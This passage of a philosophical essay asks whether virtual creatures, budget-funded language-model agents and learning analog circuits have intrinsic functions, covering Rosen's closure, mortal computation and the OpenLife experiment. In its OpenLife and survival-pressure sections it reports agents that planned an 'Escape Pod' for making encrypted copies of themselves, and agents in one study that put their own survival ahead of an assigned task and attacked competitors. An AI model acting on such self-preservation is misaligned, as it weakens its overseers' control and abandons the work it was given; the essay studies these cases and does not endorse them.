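The objection is strongest against norns and the membrane on the grid, because the data in those programs stand for chemicals that aren't there. It is weaker against Tierra and the soup, because the copying in them physically happens. When one string copies itself over another, the machine does physical work to give a region of memory the same pattern of charges as its neighbour.

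Bishop and Nasuto would object that the physical facts alone don't determine which computation a machine performs, because that also depends on how an observer divides up the machine's states and draws its boundaries. This is much less of a problem for copying than for meaning. If we swapped the labels 0 and 1, the second region would still match the first, and the first would still be the cause of the match. The soup therefore contains real copies, and the question is whether copying a pattern counts as making a part.

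### Pausing a creature

Hinrichs and colleagues base another argument on dusty plasmas, electrically charged gases containing fine grains of dust. The grains repel one another, but a steady flow of charged particles also creates attractions between them at certain distances. Hinrichs and colleagues say the grains can then form strings and helices, which fall apart at once if the flow stops. Citing a 2025 paper by Ehud Ahissar, Daniel Polani and Merav Ahissar, they say a simulation of the same plasma can instead be suspended indefinitely. Hinrichs and colleagues call this difference "philosophically decisive" because they think only a system under threat of dissolution can have anything at stake.

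Whether something can be paused doesn't settle much about whether its parts have functions. Clinics can freeze human embryos for decades, so something that can be paused may still have parts with functions. The organizational account gives the parts of a candle flame no functions, even though a flame can't be paused.

Pausing a virtual world also stops its clock, so its creatures don't decay during the pause. Cold similarly slows both decay and repair in an embryo. Someone has to pause the program or write software that does. Since precariousness depends on the actual circumstances, a creature may be precarious in a world that nobody is going to save, even though somebody could.

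A stronger objection draws on a distinction of Lerchner's that Hinrichs and colleagues also use. A computer changes state because voltages cross thresholds, whatever the states represent. The survival of a virtual creature usually makes no difference to its energy supply. When a string in the soup is overwritten, the processor carries on and draws about the same power, whereas a bacterium brings in its own food and stops doing so when it dies.

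### Whether a computer can model closure

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen thought that the problem went deeper, and that a computer could not even model the organization of a living thing. Cornish-Bowden and Cárdenas (2007), in *Bringing Chemistry to Life*, explain his starting point. Enzymes carry out metabolism, but they break down, so the cell has to replace them. Replacing them takes other catalysts, which also need replacing, and so on without end. An organism avoids this regress because its metabolism also makes the catalysts that do the replacing. It can therefore make all of its own efficient causes, and Rosen called such a system "closed to efficient causation".

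In symbols, metabolism f turns food A into products B, so f(A) = B. A replacement process Φ makes f out of those products, so Φ(B) = f. Something must also make Φ, and Rosen let B do it, so B(f) = Φ. The system therefore makes f, B and Φ itself. Rosen argued that no computer program could capture a loop like this because the calculation would never end.

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, showed that the equations do have a computable solution. They used the lambda calculus, a formal language for functions in which a function can take itself as its input. The idea is easiest to see in a condensed version of Rosen's loop, f = f(f). Let G be the function that applies its input to itself, so that G(x) = x(x). The lambda calculus contains an operator Y such that Y(F) = F(Y(F)) for any function F. Setting f = Y(G) gives f = G(f) =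 f(f).

A program that runs this solution never halts. Mossio, Longo and Stewart think Rosen may have counted only calculations that finish as computable, whereas the standard theory includes those that don't. The broader definition seems better here, since we wouldn't expect a model of staying alive to reach an answer and stop.

Chemists have simulated a small closed system directly. In the model of Piedrafita, Montero and colleagues (2010), in *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System*, the environment supplies three substances, S, T and U, which combine as follows:

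- STU catalyses the joining of S and T into ST.
- SU catalyses the joining of ST and U into STU.
- STU also catalyses the joining of S and U into SU.

All three products decay. The system can't start without a catalyst, but a small amount of STU is enough if decay is slow. In one set of runs, the minimum starting concentration was 0.135 units, and with faster decay it was 11.46. Below the minimum, everything fell to zero. When Piedrafita and colleagues removed all the STU from a running system, the remaining molecules rebuilt it and the system returned to its previous state. But if the decay rate rose past a critical value, the system collapsed, and lowering the rate again did not restore it. Their treatment of thermodynamics was also more careful than the 1974 model's, because the environment kept supplying ingredients for reactions that run downhill overall. *Simulating a Model of Metabolic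 Closure* (2013) describes another implementation of a simple system of Rosen's type.

These results do not fully refute Rosen. Cornish-Bowden and Cárdenas concede that nothing in the earlier version of their model determines which molecule catalyses which reaction. With three molecules and three reactions, there are 3³ = 27 possible assignments, and the modellers chose one. In a test tube, the shapes of the molecules would determine the assignment. In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) accept that a computer can simulate living things in particular respects, but deny that any algorithm fully captures how a living thing produces the conditions of its own existence.

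Whether closure is computable matters less to the dispute about function than it first appears. Even Mossio, Longo and Stewart accept Rosen's observation that no Turing machine people have built makes its own reading head. A real enzyme acts on other molecules, but a simulated enzyme is data that the machine operates on. So if closure is computable, a program can describe it correctly without necessarily having it. If closure isn't computable, a computer might still have it by some means other than running an algorithm, such as making its own hardware.

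### Why the decay should have to be physical

A defender of virtual creatures can accept all this and say that critics are looking for decay in the wrong place. An organism is precarious even though its atoms last for billions of years, because cells only rearrange atoms, and the arrangement decays. Likewise, creatures in a program only rearrange the charges stored in transistors, and within their world their parts run down and they have to replace them. If the dispute over the glider is about which level of description to choose, the defender can ask why chemistry should be the right level for a cell but the grid should not be the right level for a creature made of links.

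One answer is that a programmer chose the decay rate. In the 1974 model, changing a single number stops links from disintegrating, and the membrane then lasts forever without repair. But a cell doesn't set the rates at which its proteins decay either. Physics and temperature do, and the cell has to replace what it loses. Where a world's laws come from therefore seems to make little difference to the things that live in it.

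*Naturalizing relevance realization* gives a better answer by arguing that closure can occur only far from equilibrium, because an organism must do physical work to rebuild its parts. In a virtual world, the processor does all the work. It spends energy both to make a link and to break one, and a link that disintegrates releases no energy that another process could use. In a cell, molecules make and break other molecules, and the energy released by one reaction can drive the next. The rules of a virtual world also apply only while a machine runs them, whereas the laws of chemistry need no machine.

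This difference is real, but it concerns what carries out the processes, not how they depend on one another. In the soup, a string really does exist because an earlier string contained a copying loop. Maturana and Varela took a middle position. According to Boden, they did not regard Milan Zeleny's 1977 version of the grid model as real life because its self-production did not take place "in the physical space". They thus accepted that self-production can happen in a virtual world, but held that life also requires physical embodiment. The corresponding view of function would be that the parts of virtual creatures have functions in their own world, while only the parts of physical systems have functions in ours.

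The defender has to set some limit, or quantities in any spreadsheet will count as having functions. In the simulation of S, T and U, the amount of STU is a number that depends on other numbers and helps to determine them. When it reaches zero, the computer still stores it and nothing has broken down, whereas overwriting a string in the soup destroys its pattern. The case for functions is much stronger for creatures made of many separate parts in memory than for quantities in an equation.

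### Measuring closure

Hinrichs and colleagues try to replace some of this argument with measurement. They list five quantities and say that a system must score well on all of them to be a candidate for life:

- Energy flow: Q = dF_in/dt must be at least some minimum, where F_in is the free energy that has entered the system.
- Entropy production: σ = dS_env/dt must be positive, where S_env is the entropy of the surroundings.
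- Closure: Φ_closure, explained below, must be much greater than 1.
- Information maintenance: R_info = h_passive − h_driven must be positive. Each h measures how quickly the system's next state becomes unpredictable from its present one, first without the energy flow and then with it.
- Noise sensitivity: χ_noise = ∂⟨O⟩/∂η must be positive but not too large, where ⟨O⟩ is the average of some measure of the system's order and η is the amount of noise. Added noise must also raise entropy production and must not reduce closure.

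The closure measure compares how well a system's own past predicts its future with how well its surroundings do:

Φ_closure = [I(own past; own future) / (I(surroundings; own future) + ε)] × (1 − e^(−I(inside; outside)/ε))

Here I stands for mutual information, how many bits one thing reveals about another, and ε is a small constant. Suppose the system's past gives 3 bits of information about its next state, the surroundings give 0.1, and the inside and outside currently share 0.05. With ε = 0.01, the first factor is about 27 and the second is almost 1, so Φ_closure is about 27. For a completely isolated system, the second factor is 0, which excludes things that merely stay as they are, such as a sealed box.

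To test the measures, Hinrichs and colleagues simulated two sets of equations. The first produces convection patterns, which they used as an example of a driven system without closure. The second, the Gray–Scott equations, describes chemicals that react and spread. It can produce spots that grow and divide, which they used as an example of a self-maintaining system. The table also includes their reported results for dusty plasmas and the soup of self-copying programs.

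| Measure | Convection (simulated) | Dividing spots (simulated) | Dusty plasma | Digital soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy flow and entropy production | Assumed from the outside drive | Not reported | Entropy production measured in experiments | Treated as lacking, because the hardware is called "equilibrium" |
| Closure, as the share of prediction due to the system's own past | 0.948 | 0.988 | Argued for, but no figure | Zero "by construction" |
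| Information maintenance | +0.69 | −0.69 | Argued for, but no figure | Not reported |
| Noise sensitivity | 0.55 | 1.07 | Argued for, but no figure | Not reported |
| Inherited information (H_high) | Not reported | Not reported | No sign of inheritance | Rises from about 0 to a plateau |

Hinrichs and colleagues found that information maintenance and noise sensitivity separated the two simulated systems, but in the opposite direction from what they had predicted. The closure measure barely separated them. They attribute these results to having observed each system through a single number, the amount of variation across the pattern, which mostly reflects how active the system is. The systems differed more clearly in their number of separate pieces, with 192 small ones in the chemical system and 64 larger ones in the convection pattern. But having many small pieces isn't the same as closure,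 since a pile of gravel has them too. Hinrichs and colleagues accept that the two aren't the same, and say that they have not measured any difference in closure.

Hinrichs and colleagues inferred the soup's value of zero, rather than measuring it, from the premise that a program on equilibrium hardware cannot have closure far from equilibrium. Anyone who thinks that virtual creatures can have closure rejects this premise. "Equilibrium hardware" is also a strange description of a working computer, which gives off heat all the time and has to keep refreshing its memory. That memory would probably even pass the test for information maintenance, since its contents stay the same when the power is on and become unpredictable when it is off.

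The formula for Φ_closure includes no term for matter or energy, so it can be applied to the soup. Suppose the soup still consists of random strings, a screen displays a ten-bit number calculated from them, and nothing else outside carries any information about them. The soup holds about 67 million bits, and a single interaction changes at most 128 bytes, so its past predicts almost all of its next state. The screen can supply at most ten bits. Φ_closure would then be in the millions, although the soup contains no self-copying programs yet. Without the screen, it would be zero. As written, the formula therefore depends heavily on how much information the surroundings carry about a system, which has little to do with whether the system builds its own parts.

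The test on the two sets of equations has a similar problem. Both patterns existed only in a computer, though Hinrichs and colleagues describe the test as a physical comparison. If the results apply to closure in real chemicals, that is because the simulation has the same pattern of dependence as the chemicals. A measure that responds only to that pattern gives the same result for a real chemical system and a faithful simulation of it, so it can't show that simulations lack closure.

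The plasma raises the question of what counts as making a part. Its dust grains are durable and come from outside, like the transistors of a memory chip, and only their arrangement needs upkeep. Hinrichs and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory plasmas depend on a voltage and a gas flow that the experimenter supplies, and so are not closed in Rosen's strict sense. If plasmas still count as autonomous, it must be because a helix of grains channels the flow of charged particles that holds it together, since plasmas don't make their own components. The charges in a memory chip, by contrast, do nothing to cause their own refreshing. Changing the data in a chip doesn't affect the refreshing, so the matching test for a plasma would be to disturb the helix and see whether the flow changes.

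## Programs with a survival budget and computation tied to its hardware

The charges in a memory chip don't influence their own upkeep, but an engineer can give a program something to lose by making its behaviour affect whether it keeps running. The simplest way is to make the program pay for its own computing. Another way to give a program something to lose is to tie what it has learned to one piece of hardware, so that nobody can save the knowledge when the hardware breaks.

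### OpenLife's agents and their money

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents built around large language models, which are neural networks trained to produce text. An agent's model remembers nothing between sessions. OpenLife surrounds it with programs that store memories, watch for messages, evaluate the results of past actions and suggest what to do next. A scheduler wakes the agent at intervals, and each time the agent reads text files in which it has described itself and how it should act. It can rewrite these files for the next session.

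The software subtracts the cost of every model call from the agent's budget. Masumori and colleagues call this budget the agent's metabolism and count running out as death. They gave the agents no task except to keep themselves going. Their account covers about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026.

The agent called sami spent 85 per cent of its budget on waking up, according to its post on DEV Community, a website for programmers. At first the scheduler woke it every five minutes, even at night, and each waking cost a few cents. At three cents each, 288 wakings a day would cost more than $8. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

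The agents found it much harder to earn money than to save it. They posted a lot but got little response, and websites blocked their attempts to sell things. They then wrote fewer, more distinctive pieces. Around day 79, sami compiled its essays into a short book, and about a week later a stranger bought a copy for $5. No agent earned enough to avoid using up the $600 starting balance, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. Masumori and colleagues don't report that any agent shut down for good.

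People also opened accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for. The agents needed much of this help because websites require users to provide phone numbers and pass tests designed to keep programs out.

The agents did more unprompted over the twelve weeks, but the budget may not be the reason. In late April the researchers deleted a standard instruction not to pursue self-preservation and instead described the agents as artificial life. Activity rose steeply afterwards. Masumori and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of the new wording from anything that emerged by itself. They also had no comparison group of agents without a budget.

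### What the money buys

The budget buys calls to a model. For five of the six agents, a company runs that model on servers that also handle many other customers' requests. During a call, the computation needs electricity like any other running process, so it meets the energy condition. But when an agent runs out of money, its software stops making calls, while the servers stay powered and carry on with other work. The sixth agent used a local model, so its budget was presumably just a number in its software.

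Nothing decays when the money runs out. The agent's memories and self-descriptions stay on a drive, and the model stays on the company's servers. To revive the agent, someone would add money and let it read its files, as it does at every waking. In sami's words, each time "a slightly different version of me reads the same files". An agent's death would therefore differ from its sleep only in that nobody had paid for the next waking. The agents also planned for the loss of a machine, with a procedure they called Escape Pod. An encrypted copy of an agent can move elsewhere only after the others agree that its host has died.

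An OpenLife agent is easy to restart, but that doesn't settle whether its parts have functions, just as being easy to pause didn't settle it for virtual creatures. Unlike a thawed embryo, though, the agent restarts using a model, servers and accounts that other people made.

The agent does write some of the files it restarts from. These files shape the next session, which may rewrite them, and Masumori and colleagues call this a limited "self-reconstructive loop". A helper program also builds some of the scripts that an agent needs. These files and scripts are the best candidates for parts that the system itself produces. But like the enzymes of the everlasting cell, the files don't need to be continually remade, because each one lasts until something edits or deletes it.

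How much the budget depends on what the agent does also matters. Before 9 May, an agent could last longer by spending less, but hardly any of its actions brought in money. After 9 May, the agent received the allowance whatever it did, so its survival depended even less on its behaviour.

Masumori and colleagues don't claim to have created artificial life, and they explicitly say they claim neither closure nor autopoiesis. They also observe that a language model that solves assigned problems well is much worse at finding and solving problems whose solutions would keep it running.

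### Knowledge that dies with its hardware

In 2022, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton introduced the idea of mortal computation. Engineers can copy an ordinary neural network's weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts, to another computer, so the network's knowledge survives if the first computer breaks. Hinton proposed hardware whose learned values would work only in the device that learned them, so that the computation "dies with the hardware", as *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him.

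The same paper explains why ordinary software is immortal in this sense. Each family of processors follows a published set of commands, and a program is a sequence of those commands, so any chip that follows the set can run it. The paper defines a mortal computation as one that is not immortal, a definition that doesn't mention energy or decay.

Hinton was mainly interested in saving energy. Digital chips use extra power to make every signal clearly a 0 or a 1, which lets different chips behave identically. An analog chip calculates with the currents and voltages themselves and can use much less power, but no two analog chips are exactly alike. Learning that happens on the chip can exploit that chip's peculiarities. Hinton's later summary, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), explains that a younger analog computer could still acquire an older one's knowledge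 by learning to imitate its outputs, but that this would be slow. According to a press report quoted by New Savanna (2022), Hinton also suggested that people might "grow" such hardware instead of making it in expensive factories.

*Every body's gotta eat* holds that a system has something at stake only if it could disintegrate for good. OpenLife's agents don't meet this requirement, but an analog chip does if no other chip has its knowledge, because that knowledge is lost for good when the chip burns out. However, permanent loss alone doesn't make a system precarious, since a vase can also be lost for good. Hinton's idea doesn't require the hardware to prevent its own decay.

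### Circuits that learn in place

A recent simulation gives some idea of how tightly learning can bind knowledge to a device. In *The Reciprocal tau-Cell*, Jin and Chaffey (2026) simulated an analog circuit of about 600 transistors that learns to identify three species of iris from four measurements of each flower. They trained the network in software and copied the weights into simulated circuits whose transistors switched on at randomly different voltages, as real transistors do. With differences of about 5 millivolts, median accuracy on new flowers fell to 76.7 per cent, against about 90 per cent for the software. They then continued training the four worst circuits, which had scored between 53 and 63 per cent, each on its own simulated hardware. Accuracy rose to between 88 and 96 per cent.

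The weights in these four circuits had adapted to each circuit's flaws, as Hinton predicted. They would presumably also work badly in a different circuit, although Jin and Chaffey copied weights only from software. But the circuits started relearning from the copied weights, so a bad copy may still preserve some of the knowledge, and mortality in Hinton's sense seems to come in degrees.

Some hardware that learns in place isn't mortal. Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, trained physical chips with up to 8,064 memristors, devices whose resistance depends on the voltages they have received. They used Forward-Forward, a method from the same 2022 paper by Hinton. The network receives some examples with the right label and some with a wrong one, and each layer adjusts to respond strongly to the correctly labelled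 examples and weakly to the others. The chips learned to distinguish four bear species with 89.5 per cent accuracy, against 90.0 per cent with the standard training method.

The chips retained this training for at least a month without upkeep. In a separate test of 3,456 memristors, 90.7 per cent had changed only slightly after 90 days. Renaudineau and colleagues could also read the learned values, and they copied the final weights from one training run into memristors by a more conventional method. The copy initially identified about 90 per cent of the bears correctly. They later erased the training on bears, trained the same chip on birds, and then trained it on bears again.

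A circuit built by Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Embracing Imperfection in Physical Learning Networks*, comes closer to the decay condition. It is a network of resistors that adjust themselves, and each one's resistance depends on a voltage stored on a capacitor. Dillavou and colleagues trained it on two tasks in turn. The longer it practised one, the worse it became at the other, because every adjustment included a small systematic error. For a single voltage G, their model amounts to

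dG/dt = −m(G − G*) + B

Here G* is the voltage that solves the task, m is how strongly training pulls G back towards it, and B is the error. Training and the error balance when G = G* + B/m, so strong training keeps the voltage close to the right value. If the current task doesn't depend on this voltage, m is zero and the error pushes G to the circuit's limit.

Here the system's own activity prevents its knowledge from degrading. But the error comes from the same adjustments, so training partly repairs damage it causes. Someone also has to keep supplying the examples, and the transistors and capacitors remain whatever happens to the voltages.

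In *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, Ma (2026) simulated much larger networks of this type, including one that generates text from a vocabulary of 122 tokens (pieces of text). The simulated circuits learned despite hardware flaws. But what they learned is not mortal, because anyone with the simulation's files can copy it.

### When repair means retraining

Memristors wear out, and some get permanently stuck at zero or high conductance. In *STAR*, Khan, Han and Sengupta (2026) propose a method they call self-repair, modelled on astrocytes, brain cells that adjust healthy connections when others fail. The method records typical activity in the healthy network. After some devices fail, it retrains the rest to reproduce that activity, without needing to know which ones are stuck. In image recognition tests, this recovered up to nearly 60 per cent more accuracy than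 ordinary retraining.

The stuck devices remain stuck while the others compensate for them, as a healthy kidney does for a failed one, and each new fault leaves fewer devices to do the work. This kind of repair restores what the network can do without making new parts, so it doesn't help meet the production condition.

*Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026) contrasts silicon and copper, which barely change as they compute, with neural tissue, which consumes its own structure as it works. According to the paper, no engineered system does this. Memristor chips come close in one respect, because in experiments by Renaudineau and colleagues each learning pulse dissolved a little of the conducting thread inside a device. But when a memristor has used up its range, external equipment has to restore the thread, whereas brain cells make their own replacement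 proteins.

### A broader definition of a mortal computer

Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, require much more than Hinton did. On their definition, a mortal computer must:

- have a boundary with its surroundings, and an internal structure that reflects them;
- have certain states that it needs to maintain in order to persist;
- regulate itself to stay in those states, for example by not overheating;
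- respond to its surroundings, learn, and change its own structure;
- have hardware and software designed together.

Ororbia and Friston describe each process in the fourth requirement as reducing "variational free energy", a statistical measure related to how surprising the system's inputs are. This differs from thermodynamic free energy, the energy available to do work, although they argue that the two have the same minima.

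They distinguish three classes of mortal computer. A homeostatic one corrects disturbances, and an allostatic one also anticipates them. An autopoietic one can also repair and replicate itself, and it is the only class that has to make its own parts. Their example of a homeostatic mortal computer is W. Ross Ashby's homeostat, an electromechanical device that tried new switch settings whenever a variable left its permitted range. Someone could switch it off, store it for years and switch it on again, so a machine can meet their definition of a mortal computer without meeting the production or decay condition.

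Ororbia and Friston's description of the autopoietic class is very close to basic autonomy. A system in this class has a boundary, equipment for producing the system from within, and pumps and filters that control what crosses the boundary. Its body breaks down and has to rebuild itself from raw materials. Ororbia repeats the demand for structures that can change and repair themselves in a contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026). None of the analog circuits described above does this. Ororbia and Friston's examples include xenobots, tiny machines made from frog cells, and organoids, tissues grown from stem cells. Both have a metabolism because they consist of living cells.

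Their most interesting example is a nonliving system that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask built in the 1950s. He put platinum electrodes into a dish of acidic solution and ran a current between them, and threads of metallic iron formed. Current flows through the threads because they conduct better than the solution, and a thread without current dissolves back into the acid. The longer a network of threads had been growing stably, the more slowly it broke down.

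These threads meet the energy condition, and they largely meet the decay condition, since carrying current keeps a thread from dissolving. They also partly meet the production condition, because the thread channels the current that deposits more iron, whereas a candle flame can't make its own wick. But the experimenter supplied the current and the solution, and a plain thread does only one job, so on the organizational account its parts would have no functions. Ororbia and Friston report that the threads also grew structures that acted as sensors when the experimenter rewarded this. If such structures helped to bring in current without anyone rewarding them, they could plausibly have functions.

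The table compares OpenLife with analog hardware that learns in place.

| | Survival budget in OpenLife | Knowledge tied to analog hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Energy condition | Met only while a process is running | Not met by memristors, which keep their settings without power. Voltages on capacitors fade |
| Production condition | Others make the model and the servers. The agent writes files and some scripts | Factories make the devices, and learning changes only their settings |
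| Decay condition | Not met, because the files and the model remain intact | Partly met, because knowledge can be lost for good, but the system usually does nothing to prevent this |
| How to recover from a shutdown or breakdown | Add money and reload the files | Train a new device, perhaps starting from an imperfect copy |
| Whether behaviour affects survival | Yes, mainly through spending | Usually not |

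### Whether dependence that changes behaviour is enough

Defenders of budgets can argue that what matters is whether an agent's actions affect its continuation, and whether this in turn affects how it acts, rather than whether it physically decays. Page (2026) makes a general argument of this kind in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, listing six operations that any system must perform to persist in a changing environment and arguing that it doesn't matter what the system is made of. One of the six is valence, the judging of things as good or bad for the system's own persistence. Page thinks today's AI models lack valence because their developers decide what counts as good.

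A budget could fill this gap. Suppose an agent has $90 left, spends $15 a day and earns $5. It has nine days to spend less or earn more. In Barandiaran's terms it is in the precarious region, and a routine that wakes it too often fails by a standard that doesn't depend on what any user wants. People depend on money too, and a tenant's need to pay rent is real even though rent isn't food.

Some experiments suggest that language models respond to survival pressure. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a simulated grid where moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1 and reproducing used 150. Agents died when they ran out of energy. The researchers didn't tell the agents to survive, yet when resources were scarce, some put their own survival ahead of an assigned task and attacked competitors.

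The agents' energy was a number in a program, like a norn's glucose. Language models learn from text written by people who want to stay alive, and may copy their self-protective behaviour whether or not anything is at stake. Such behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an agent depends on anything.

Behaviour also changes with the instructions. Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, built a simulation in which agents pay for the text they generate and earn energy by answering questions. The cost of a call is

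C = 0.015 × T × √S

where T is the number of tokens and S is the size of the model. Producing 2,000 tokens costs a model of size 4 about 60 units and a model of size 9 about 90, and a correct answer to an easy question earns 200. An agent with no energy is deactivated until another agent donates some. Hansen and colleagues say that they use "survival" only as an analogy.

The experimenters told some groups of agents to maximize their own energy and others to maximize the group's. Agents told to maximize the group's energy gave some of their own away to reactivate others, and were sometimes deactivated as a result. The rules about running out of energy were the same in both conditions, so changing the wording of the goal was enough to change what the agents protected.

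A defender can fairly reply that people sacrifice themselves too. The kidneys of someone on hunger strike still work well or badly, whatever the person has decided. Likewise, an agent that ran out of energy stopped, whatever its instructions. But if so, the standard for working well or badly comes from the dependence itself, whether or not the agent notices or cares. The standard doesn't require changes in behaviour, and such changes don't prove that it exists.

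It is unclear whether dependence on money is the kind of dependence that intrinsic function requires. A tenant without money will eventually starve, because the body runs down whatever anyone decides. An OpenLife agent stops because software checks its balance, which the researchers were free to top up. This difference would matter less for an agent that had to pay a real bill and had nobody to rescue it, because its running would then depend on its own success. Even then, its files would survive a failure.

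Some of the agent's parts might even need upkeep. Suppose it wrote a script that sold something online, and the income paid for the model calls it used to repair the script whenever a website changed. The script would help keep the agent running, and would stop working if the agent stopped. This would be a loop of production and maintenance, but it would consist entirely of code and would still run on a model and servers that other people had built. The only OpenLife agent to earn anything did so from a book, which needed no repairs.
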